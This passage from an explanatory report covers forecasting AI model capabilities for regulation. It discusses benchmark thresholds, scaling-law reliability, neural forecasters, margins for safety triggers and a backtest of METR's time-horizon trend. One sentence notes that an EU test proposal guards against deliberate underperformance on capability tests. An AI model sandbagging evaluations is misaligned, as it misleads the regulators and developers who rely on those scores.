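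A regulator with access to benchmark scores could use this method even when a developer keeps its training compute secret. For example, the regulator could use cheap tests to estimate how a model would do on a slow and expensive one. The method is less helpful before training, because the model has no scores yet. The forecaster has to estimate the model's abilities from planned compute, using the line that relates compute to ability in that developer's earlier models, and a new training method can change that line.

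### A proposed test for the EU

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned this method into a test that a regulator could apply. The test is meant to determine whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, which the EU's compute threshold measures only crudely. The three wrote the proposal as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

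The regulator would keep a table of models and their scores on a set of benchmarks, and calculate the combination that best captures general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six benchmarks, two of which test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks. Their worked example uses the other four and 33 models:

$$\text{score} = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,H + 1.98\,P - 5.25$$

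Here M is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; G is accuracy on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions; H is accuracy on the hardest level of a mathematics test; and P is the score on HumanEval, a programming test. The regulator would choose a reference model that it considers just capable enough to count as having high-impact capabilities. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99 on the formula, so any model scoring at least 0.99 would also count.

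Anyone with a model's four test scores can check the result, but rounding again causes problems. Entering GPT-4o's scores (73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%) into the published equation gives 0.98, so the reference model falls just short of the threshold it defines. The next model down, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and would have needed only about 1.6 more points on GPQA-diamond to pass.

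To save effort, a provider would run the tests in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and low scores on the science and mathematics tests would also end the process. Only stronger models would take the expensive agent tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues stress that the cut-offs are illustrative, and their proposal includes measures against deliberate underperformance.

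They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within a point of its maximum, because its scores would no longer distinguish them. They thought this might already have happened to HumanEval by May 2025, and by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Frequent updates keep the threshold from going out of date, but each new set of benchmarks also changes the weights, so scores from different editions aren't directly comparable and the method is harder to backtest.

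The exact weights matter less than the equation suggests, because all four benchmarks contribute almost equally. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that a plain average would lose very little, and when they removed any one benchmark, about 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Bad measurements are a bigger danger. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed and flagged the error, but the equation processed the false scores like any others.

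As it stands, the proposal classifies finished models. A provider could use it to make a forecast by predicting the benchmark scores, for instance with Krajewski's law, and entering the predicted scores. It could do this to argue before the end of training that its model is an exception to the EU's presumption. The result would still concern general ability and not any particular danger, so a model could fall below the line and still be unusually good at biology.

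### How often the trend holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) make the main case against this kind of forecasting in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed a smooth trend that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little pattern to extrapolate.

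Small changes in the setup also changed the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections. On a conversational question-answering test, one collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two studies that had used several of the same training collections and ten of the same tasks. On one common-sense task, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

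The 39% figure is not quite the success rate of the methods above, because Lourie and colleagues looked for straight lines. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure, although a logistic curve can describe one. This only partly defends those methods, because a forecaster whose small models are all still at the bottom of the S can't tell where the rise will start. Lourie and colleagues also accept that better methods might overcome the problem, and Krajewski's results a few months later suggest that careful work can do so on well-behaved benchmarks.

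A rule-writer could choose a benchmark where the trend is known to hold, but the most predictable benchmark may have little to do with the danger. It would therefore be reasonable to ask the developer to show that the formula has worked on the exact test the rule uses, with the same question format and scoring.

### Why two famous laws disagreed

Even forecasts of loss, the most reliable step in forecasting capabilities, have gone badly wrong because of details that looked harmless. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under Kaplan's law and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

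Developers had built GPT-3 and several later models with Kaplan's law in mind. Hoffmann and colleagues then followed their own law to train a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) says the conflicting estimates led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

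Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one choice at a time. The table shows the exponent for one of their two datasets.

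| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, the opening stretch of training with small steps | 0.60 |
| Also fit the fall in the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune other training settings for each model size, with no such fall | 0.50 |

The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. Choices that few readers of the original paper would have questioned had larger effects.

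Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers, and had studied mostly small models, where this table holds a large share of the parameters. When Pearce and Song recalculated Hoffmann's law with the same omission and the same small model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The two explanations differ partly because they address different numbers. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce Kaplan's raw result of 0.88, while 0.73 is the result after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for the amount of data in each training step.

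Both accounts describe errors that affected small models most. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up was the same length for every model, so some small models reached their best use of compute before the warm-up had finished.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the main results barely changed whichever count they used. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, the curve shifts but its slope stays the same. But when they shifted every model's count by the same number of parameters, which changes a small model's count by a far larger percentage than a large one's, the fitted exponent on model size ranged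 from 0.20 to 0.48.

A reviewer should check most carefully for differences in how the developer handles small and large runs. The forecast for the large model will tend to be too high if the developer trains its small models carelessly, which makes improvement with scale look steeper than it is, or if it tunes them more carefully than the large model it later releases. For a safety rule, it is more worrying if the developer improves its training method after the small runs, because the old curve will then underestimate the large model's capabilities.

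## Forecasting with a trained model

A forecaster who uses a formula has to choose the shape of the curve in advance, whereas a neural network can learn it from records of past runs. NeuNeu, from Hu and colleagues, forecasts benchmark scores partway through a run. NCPL, from Zhang and colleagues, forecasts loss from the developer's plan before the run starts.

### How NeuNeu makes a forecast

NeuNeu bases its forecasts partly on the model's past scores. It receives only the compute used between tests, not the total, so a small model's record looks much like a large one's.

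NeuNeu's other input is the probability that the half-trained model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text. A formula would use only the average loss on this text, but two models with the same average loss can have different strengths. For instance, one may be mediocre throughout while the other is excellent on news stories and poor on code. NeuNeu can detect such differences because it receives the individual probabilities.

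Four layers of filters each shorten the list of probabilities by a factor of about 16, leaving 256 numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines these with the record of scores. It returns five numbers, which the real score should fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively.

To get outputs with that meaning, Hu and colleagues trained the network with a lopsided penalty:

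$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

Here y is the score the model reached, q is one of the five outputs, and τ is the probability that goes with it. For the 90% output, a result one point above q is penalized 0.9 and a result one point below is penalized 0.1. The average penalty is smallest when about nine in ten results fall below q.

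The training data came from 144 public runs, which covered 24 text collections and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues cut each run off at many points and trained the network to predict the later scores. They also deleted 40% of the earlier scores at random so that the network would learn to handle incomplete records. The network has about 20 million parameters and took roughly two hours to train on one graphics chip.

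### NeuNeu's results

Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs it had not trained on. Some repeated a setup from the training data with a different random starting point, and others used a text collection held back from training. The hardest tests used the Pythia family of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid, which has a different architecture from the transformers in the training data. Across all of these runs, the average error was 1.99 points for NeuNeu and 3.56 for the logistic formula.

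The gain varied a lot between tasks. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the formula's error on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, was 3.2 points and NeuNeu's was 0.7. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the formula's error was 5.7 and NeuNeu's was 5.4, so the network hardly helped. Someone writing a rule would need the error for the specific test it uses, because the average over 66 tasks could be far off for any one of them.

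NeuNeu can also forecast a benchmark that was not in its training data. When Hu and colleagues held back 13 of the 66 tasks, the error on those tasks was slightly lower than before, and lower than that of formulas fitted to those same tasks. A formula can't forecast a task it wasn't fitted to, because its constants are specific to one task. NeuNeu could therefore help with a newly written test that has no history. But the 13 tasks came from the same collection of benchmarks as the other 53, so they weren't very different from the tasks used in training.

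Another experiment tested how often the predictors could identify which of two runs would end with the better score. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the formula 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ranking runs this way helps a developer decide which one to continue, but it is less relevant to a scaling commitment, which compares one model with a fixed threshold.

### Whether the comparison was fair

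The formula's advantage was the true future loss, and NeuNeu's was the early scores. In practice, a forecaster would also have to predict the loss, which would add to the formula's error. But the formula's constants came entirely from the training runs, and Hu and colleagues did not refit them for Pythia or OLMo-Hybrid.

This probably explains the most surprising result, which is that the formula got worse as the runs became less familiar, and NeuNeu's lead was especially large on Pythia. This is surprising because one might expect a formula with four constants to hold up better in unfamiliar conditions than a network with 20 million parameters, which could memorize its training data. The later version of the paper, which includes the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and OLMo-Hybrid, fits the pattern. Between the two versions, the formula's average error rose from 3.29 to 3.56 points, while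 NeuNeu's fell from 2.04 to 1.99.

Model families score differently at the same loss, and a single early score can reveal much of the difference. In the introduction's four-choice test, which uses invented constants, the formula predicts a score of 44% at a loss of 2.8 and 76% at a loss of 2.4. If a model from a new family scores 50% at a loss of 2.8, the forecaster can move L₀ from 2.60 to 2.68 so that the curve passes through this score, which raises the forecast at a loss of 2.4 to 81%. This five-point increase is three times the average difference between NeuNeu and the formula.

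The comparison lacks a formula adjusted in this way. Hu and colleagues tested a version of NeuNeu that used only past scores and no token probabilities, and it achieved about 90% of the improvement, so the 256,000 probabilities account for only about 0.16 points. But this simpler network is more flexible than the formula and also has the early scores, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

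LC-PFN, an older network for extending learning curves, also received the first fifth of each run and did much worse than NeuNeu, so early scores aren't enough by themselves. However, LC-PFN had learned from artificial curves, not real training runs. And early results from the target run were enough to make Bhagia and colleagues' formula accurate on letter-answer tests. A refitted formula would probably close a good part of the gap on unfamiliar families, but it would still fail on tasks where scores fall as the model improves, because a logistic curve can't reverse direction.

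How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. NeuNeu was accurate on models twelve times larger than any in its training data, but it was given the first fifth of each run, so it was forecasting over a fivefold increase in compute. Bhagia and colleagues' small models used less than 1% of their targets' compute. The 1.99 points are therefore weak evidence of how well a network would do on that harder problem, which a developer faces before training.

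Hu and colleagues point out that all their tasks have a fixed set of answers, and that scores may develop differently on tasks where the model writes its own answers. They also had access only to public models. None of the 66 tasks measures a dangerous capability.

### A formula with a learned correction

The standard loss law depends only on model size and amount of data. Two models that match on both can still end with different losses if one developer chose a poor learning rate. NCPL estimates the effect of such choices.

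Zhang and colleagues first fitted the loss law to the best run at each combination of model size and data. They then calculated how far every run had ended from the law's prediction, and trained a network to predict that difference:

$$\text{forecast loss} = \underbrace{E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}}_{\text{formula}} + \underbrace{f(\text{training plan})}_{\text{learned correction}}$$

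In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model with 268 million parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens, ended with a loss 0.0235 above the formula's prediction. The network's input is a list of that run's settings, such as the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step) and the optimizer (the method for adjusting the model's parameters). The network is Qwen3-1.7B, an existing language model that the researchers adapted to return a number instead of text.

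They trained it on 3,225 runs from two open projects, Marin and StepLaw, all with models under 430 million parameters. They then tested it on held-out runs of similar size and on 1,109 runs of larger models, which had up to 1.2 billion parameters and used up to ten times as much compute as any run in the training set. The table gives the average error in loss.

| Method | Marin, familiar sizes | Marin, larger models | StepLaw, familiar sizes | StepLaw, larger models |
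|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| Network alone | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.099 |
| Formula plus learned correction | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The network alone did very well on familiar sizes but failed on larger models, where its error on the Marin runs was six times the formula's. It still ranked those runs in nearly the right order, so it had learned which settings work better, but it needed the formula to predict how loss falls with scale. This is the most useful result in either paper for a scaling commitment, because a developer who tested the network only on familiar sizes would have thought it far better than the formula.

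The correction helped on larger models, but much less than on familiar sizes. Zhang and colleagues summarize the gain over the formula as 20 to 40%. The errors on larger models work out to 30% lower on Marin and 49% lower on StepLaw, compared with more than 80% lower on familiar sizes for both.

Even these figures may overstate NCPL's advantage. The formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same size and data, however badly it was tuned, and both projects deliberately tried many settings, including poor ones. A company spending heavily on one run will tune it carefully, which leaves less for the network to correct. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a separate formula for each optimizer, which reduced NCPL's advantage on Marin's larger models from 30% to 20%.

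Where the curve for the invented four-choice test is steepest, a change of 0.01 in loss moves the score by about 0.9 points. Reducing the loss error from 0.024 to 0.017 would therefore reduce the error in the forecast score by about 0.6 points. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, found a larger error than that in predicting benchmark scores from loss, so a better loss forecast would do little to narrow a safety margin.

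### Where NCPL goes wrong

At the largest size tested, about 1.1 billion parameters, NCPL tended to underestimate performance, predicting a higher loss than the model reached. The formula's forecast was already too high, and the learned correction sometimes raised it further.

NCPL also recommended learning rates that were too large for some of these models. With 2 billion training tokens, its settings gave a loss 2.4% above the best available, while those from a simple power law came within 0.3%. With 57 billion tokens, both came within 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training runs were not varied enough, and that more data might fix the problem.

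NCPL's developers call it a proof of concept. Their data includes only two collections of training text and no mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network works on each token. They think NCPL probably can't handle an entirely new architecture or dataset without further training on such runs. Training a model with the largest parameter and token counts in their data, 1.2 billion and 193 billion, would take about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/7,000 of the EU's threshold.

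Howe's experiments give another reason to worry about changes in training method, which developers often make in their most important runs. Howe trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tried to forecast when each would suddenly start to do well on new examples, long after it had memorized its training examples. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training recipe, this forecaster lost more of its warning time than any other, because the change disrupted the signals it used to avoid false alarms. A single simpler signal still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

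### Predicting what agents can do

Many of the abilities that worry rule-writers appear only when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Developers usually teach this in post-training, which follows the main pretraining run. A base model, which has only been pretrained, often can't use the tools at all, so it scores near zero on agent benchmarks regardless of what it could do after post-training.

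In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) found a way around this for programming. They took records of leading agents' successful attempts and reran the software's tests after each code change to find the first one that fixed the problem. They then gave a base model everything in the record before that change. In one version, they measured the probability the model assigned to the successful change. In another, they asked it to pick that change out of four options, and in the third, they had it write its own.

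Across ten base models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2, all three measures ranked the models in almost the same order as their scores on a software benchmark after post-training. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The base models' scores on HumanEval, the older programming test in Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example for the EU, had a correlation of −0.39 with the benchmark scores, so models that did better on HumanEval tended to become worse agents. A rule-writer who picks an easy-to-run test because it sounds relevant could do worse than one who picks at random. But a ranking of ten models does not show whether the next one will pass a threshold of 60%.

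In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) forecast actual scores, though only within one training run of a 2.5-billion-parameter model at Meta. They post-trained copies of the model from various points in pretraining and measured how well each copy used tools. They predicted this from a weighted sum of 20 benchmark results and the gain in success from allowing 16 attempts at a problem instead of one. They fitted the weights on copies from before step 500,000 and used them unchanged on later ones. The model's average benchmark score could keep rising while its tool use after post-training stalled, so a forecast based only on the average would have been too high. This predictor learns from data, but anyone can read its weights, so it is closer to a formula than to NeuNeu.

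*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100 cheap questions to predict a finished model's scores on four agent benchmarks. When it predicted the scores of each of 14 models from the other 13, the average error was under 4 points, and the cost was less than 1% of that of the full tests. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) presents a method for predicting success on individual programming tasks, even for an agent that nobody has tested yet. Between rounds of testing, both methods could help a company decide whether another full round is urgent.

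*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) comes closest to forecasting danger, but it only proposes a method. It would use public benchmark scores to predict how much a model would help people do harm. The data would come from experiments with human participants on older models, because such experiments can take months and new models are released much faster.

Pretraining can also change an agent's abilities partway through. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model pretrained in five stages, with records of agents at work included in the data only from the third stage on. A predictor like NeuNeu, working from the early part of that run, would have no scores from after the change. It would also need the training plan, which NCPL uses, but neither predictor uses both scores and the plan.

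### Too few records of leading models

A network needs many past runs to learn from, but very few are public for the models that scaling commitments cover. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found that only seven of 62 systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. All 35 systems with public weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR result.

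Seven systems are enough to fit a line but far too few to train a model like NeuNeu. The large companies could train one on their own records, and some may have done so. No public test of NeuNeu or NCPL on a leading company's models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Simpler methods have more of a track record here. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to predict a general rating of ability, and that rating to predict agent scores. In February 2025 it forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks on a software benchmark by early 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves for the highest score that models reach with a given amount of compute. The curves fit later releases well on four of six benchmarks, but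 in mathematics the best scores kept rising above the earlier limit.

### Using AI to find a formula

A forecaster can also use AI to search for a formula and then publish it, so that outsiders can recompute the forecast even though the search may be hard to follow. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, gave eight AI agents the results of small experiments and asked each for a formula that would predict the results of larger ones. They scored the formulas by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Each agent's median score was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law.

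That comparison favours the agents, because Meng and colleagues kept only the 30 problems on which the power law had done poorly. The agents were also given every experimental result. When they had to choose which experiments to buy, their median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and nearly a third of attempts either did no better than guessing the average or produced no usable score. The agents tended to buy cheap experiments, which often left out the conditions they needed to predict larger runs. A developer that uses an agent this way should choose the experiments carefully and hold out some of its largest runs to test the formula.

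## Measuring error and setting the trigger

If a duty applies to models that score 60% or more, whether a forecast of 55% should trigger it depends on how large the errors in such forecasts tend to be and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The two kinds are a false alarm, which imposes the duty on a model that turns out to be below the threshold, and a miss, which leaves a model above the threshold without it.

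### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that the model will cross the threshold and F the cost of a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm to expect because nobody applied the duty in time. If the developer acts, the expected cost of having acted needlessly is (1 − p)F. If it waits, the expected cost of having waited wrongly is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

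$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Only this ratio matters, so whoever writes the rule doesn't have to estimate the absolute harm of a catastrophe. Choosing the ratio is a political judgement that better data on forecasts won't settle.

To get from a probability to a trigger, the rule-writer needs to know how forecast errors are spread. Suppose they follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, so that about two-thirds of results fall within σ of the forecast. Then

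$$\text{trigger} = \text{threshold} - z\,\sigma$$

where z depends on the chosen probability. For 5% it is 1.64, because a normal variable lands more than 1.64 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time.

### A worked margin

For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. The mean absolute errors that Hu and colleagues reported, 3.56 points for the logistic formula and 1.99 for NeuNeu, therefore correspond to standard deviations of 4.5 and 2.5 points. Multiplying these by 1.64 gives safety margins of 7.3 points for the formula and 4.1 for NeuNeu. With a threshold of 60%, the duty would start at a forecast of 52.7% from the formula or 55.9% from NeuNeu.

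The 5% chance of a miss applies to a model whose forecast is exactly at the trigger. Models with lower forecasts have a smaller chance of crossing the threshold.

NeuNeu's margin is 3.2 points narrower than the formula's. If scores rise by 5 points with each doubling of compute, a developer using NeuNeu could train with about 1.6 times as much compute before the duty started. The developer would also face fewer false alarms. A harmless model that would actually score 55% has about a 70% chance of triggering the duty under the formula and a 36% chance under NeuNeu.

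The margins depend on the duty, because a needless notification does much less harm than a needless halt. The ratios of harm in this table are invented.

| Duty | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Margin with the formula | Margin with NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an authority | 99 times | 1% | 10.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Start building safeguards | 19 times | 5% | 7.3 points | 4.1 points |
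| Halt a training run | 4 times | 20% | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |

The same calculation shows that a rule-writer who picks a five-point margin because it sounds prudent is implicitly treating a miss as about 7 times as bad as a false alarm if the forecast comes from the formula, and about 43 times as bad if it comes from NeuNeu. So if a rule fixes the margin in points but lets the developer choose the predictor, the developer can change how cautious the rule is.

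All of these margins come from small models, so they show how to do the calculation but should not be copied into a rule for leading models.

NeuNeu's advantage is also fairly small. If its error grew 1.8-fold relative to the formula's, the two would need the same margin. If the rule-writer still kept the 4.1-point margin, the chance of a miss at the trigger would rise from 5% to about 18%.

### What an average error hides

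A predictor that is always 2 points too low has the same mean absolute error, 2 points, as one that is exactly right nine times in ten and 20 points too low the tenth time. With a five-point margin, the first never causes a miss, but the second can forecast just under 55% for a model that goes on to score almost 75%.

Real errors often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The Laplace distribution, a common alternative with heavier tails, raises the formula's margin for the same average error from 7.3 to 8.2 points for a 5% chance of a miss, and from 10.4 to 13.9 points for a 1% chance. The strictest rules therefore depend most on rare, large errors, which developers have the least data about.

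The average error also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for ARC-Challenge, for example, were too low by more than the formula's 7.3-point margin. If a predictor tends to forecast too low on a test, the rule-writer should add the usual shortfall to the margin.

The right margin also differs between tasks. Given NeuNeu's errors in the latest results from Hu and colleagues, limiting the chance of a miss to 5% requires a margin of 1 point on HellaSwag and 11 points on BoolQ, compared with 4.1 for the average task.

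Errors usually also grow under extrapolation. Hu and colleagues found that the formula's error was around four times as large on model families and architectures that differed from the training runs as on new runs of familiar setups. A rule-writer who set a 5% margin from the familiar runs would face a 34% chance of a miss at the trigger.

NeuNeu held up better than the formula in those tests, but Zhang and colleagues' network held up much worse when it worked without a formula. From familiar model sizes to larger ones, its error relative to the formula's grew about 27-fold on one dataset and 7.5-fold on the other. That kind of extrapolation can quickly erase a 1.8-fold advantage.

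### Testing on the largest models

A developer can measure this growth in error by fitting the predictor on its smaller runs and forecasting the known results of its largest ones. The test should span the same relative increase in compute as the real forecast. If the next model will use 100 times as much compute as the runs in the fit, the developer should test forecasts across earlier 100-fold increases. Holding out runs at random would mostly test whether the predictor can fill gaps between runs of similar size.

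The held-out runs should also differ from the fitted ones in the way the next model will. When two runs share the same design and data, a predictor fitted to one can easily predict the other. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they compared ways of predicting which software tasks an AI system would solve. They sorted the tasks into 79 families and held out whole families, so that no method could do well on a task because it had been fitted to others from the same family.

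The range of losses that the runs cover also matters. Lourie and colleagues found no apparent trend in BoolQ scores in one collection of models, because the models' losses were too similar. A trend emerged in a collection with a wider range. They conclude that anyone who uses a scaling law must check it in their own setting, with plots and standard statistical diagnostics.

Even a careful developer will have trouble proving that misses are rare. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than 5% of the time, it would need 59 independent forecasts without a miss, and no company has trained that many models at the largest scale.

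Testing the same few models on many tasks doesn't solve this, because the results aren't independent. When Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same AI system at the same task, 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. A developer that reports thousands of forecasts from three large runs may have little more than three pieces of evidence about the next one. By contrast, supervisors who count misses in banks' risk forecasts can collect a new result every trading day.

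### Coverage and conformal intervals

A forecast can include an estimate of its own error. NeuNeu returns a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the share of results that fall inside the range is called coverage. In the tests, Hu and colleagues found coverage of 77.6%, so the ranges were slightly too narrow. A version of the network without the token probabilities reached 74.6%.

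A rule could use this range in place of a fixed margin. NeuNeu's top output is a score that the result should exceed only 10% of the time. If the duty starts when that output reaches 60%, the chance of a miss at the trigger should be 10%, which is appropriate if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The margin then widens as the network's predictions become more uncertain. For a 5% chance of a miss, the developer would have to retrain the network with an extra output for the 95th percentile.

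Coverage of 77.6% is encouraging, but a rule-writer needs it broken down. A safety rule should count only results above the forecast range as misses, while this figure also counts results below it. Good coverage on familiar runs can also offset poor coverage on new ones in the overall figure. The width of the ranges matters as much as how often they hold, because a forecast of 0 to 100% would always achieve perfect coverage.

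Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, a method that gives a range with guaranteed coverage and works with a formula as well as a network. The developer sets aside n past runs that it did not use to fit the predictor, forecasts each one, and sorts the errors (result minus forecast) from lowest to highest. For a chance of a miss of at most α, the upper limit for a new model is

$$\text{upper limit} = \text{forecast} + e_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

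where e₍ₖ₎ is the k-th error in the sorted list and the brackets around the formula for k mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the developer adds the worst underestimate of the 19. If that was 9 points, the trigger for a 60% threshold is 51%.

The method does not assume normal errors. If the new run is like the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. With fewer than 19 old runs, no finite margin can guarantee at most a 5% chance of a larger error, and a 1% guarantee requires 99 runs.

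"Like the old ones" is a strong condition, which statisticians call exchangeability. It means that shuffling the order of the runs, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. The next leading model fails this condition almost by definition, because the developer chose to make it larger than all earlier models. Calibrating on past jumps of the same size helps, because the developer then need only assume that this jump resembles earlier ones, although a new training method can break that assumption too.

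The guarantee is also an average over many new runs. A predictor could meet it and still miss often on unusually capable models, which the rule is meant to catch, as long as it almost never missed on ordinary ones.

### Backtesting a published trend

Capability forecasts for leading models have a short public record, but METR's time horizon allows one useful backtest. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software tasks, fits a curve for how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

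In March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour and estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. This is a parametric law with two constants and the date as its only input. Twenty months later, in November 2026, it implied

$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times the forecast. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until around December 2027, so a company that had timed its safeguards by that trend would have been about 13 months late.

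But the two figures come from different tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its existing tasks were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour figure is for the new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

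Tasks that take people an hour may differ in difficulty for AI systems between the new set and the old one. Nguyen and Fithian found that on 228 of METR's earlier tasks, difficulty for AI systems barely changed between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the old relationship between time and difficulty. If difficulty also barely changes across part of the new range, horizons could rise sharply without much gain in ability.

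The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the earlier tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for these estimates and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still gives nearly 12 hours, well above the forecast of 7.

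Results from before the change of tasks point in the same direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, when the seven-month trend implied about 2. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, when the trend implied 3. The 95% interval for that estimate was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the trend. The March 2025 trend was therefore clearly too slow, though how far it missed in November is uncertain.

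METR had acknowledged from the start that growth might have sped up in 2024. A doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours for November 2026, much closer to the reported figure. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary, reports that by early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR's arithmetic was correct, but the forecast depended on whether to extrapolate from a long record of slower growth or from a few recent models that suggested faster growth, and the formula couldn't settle that.

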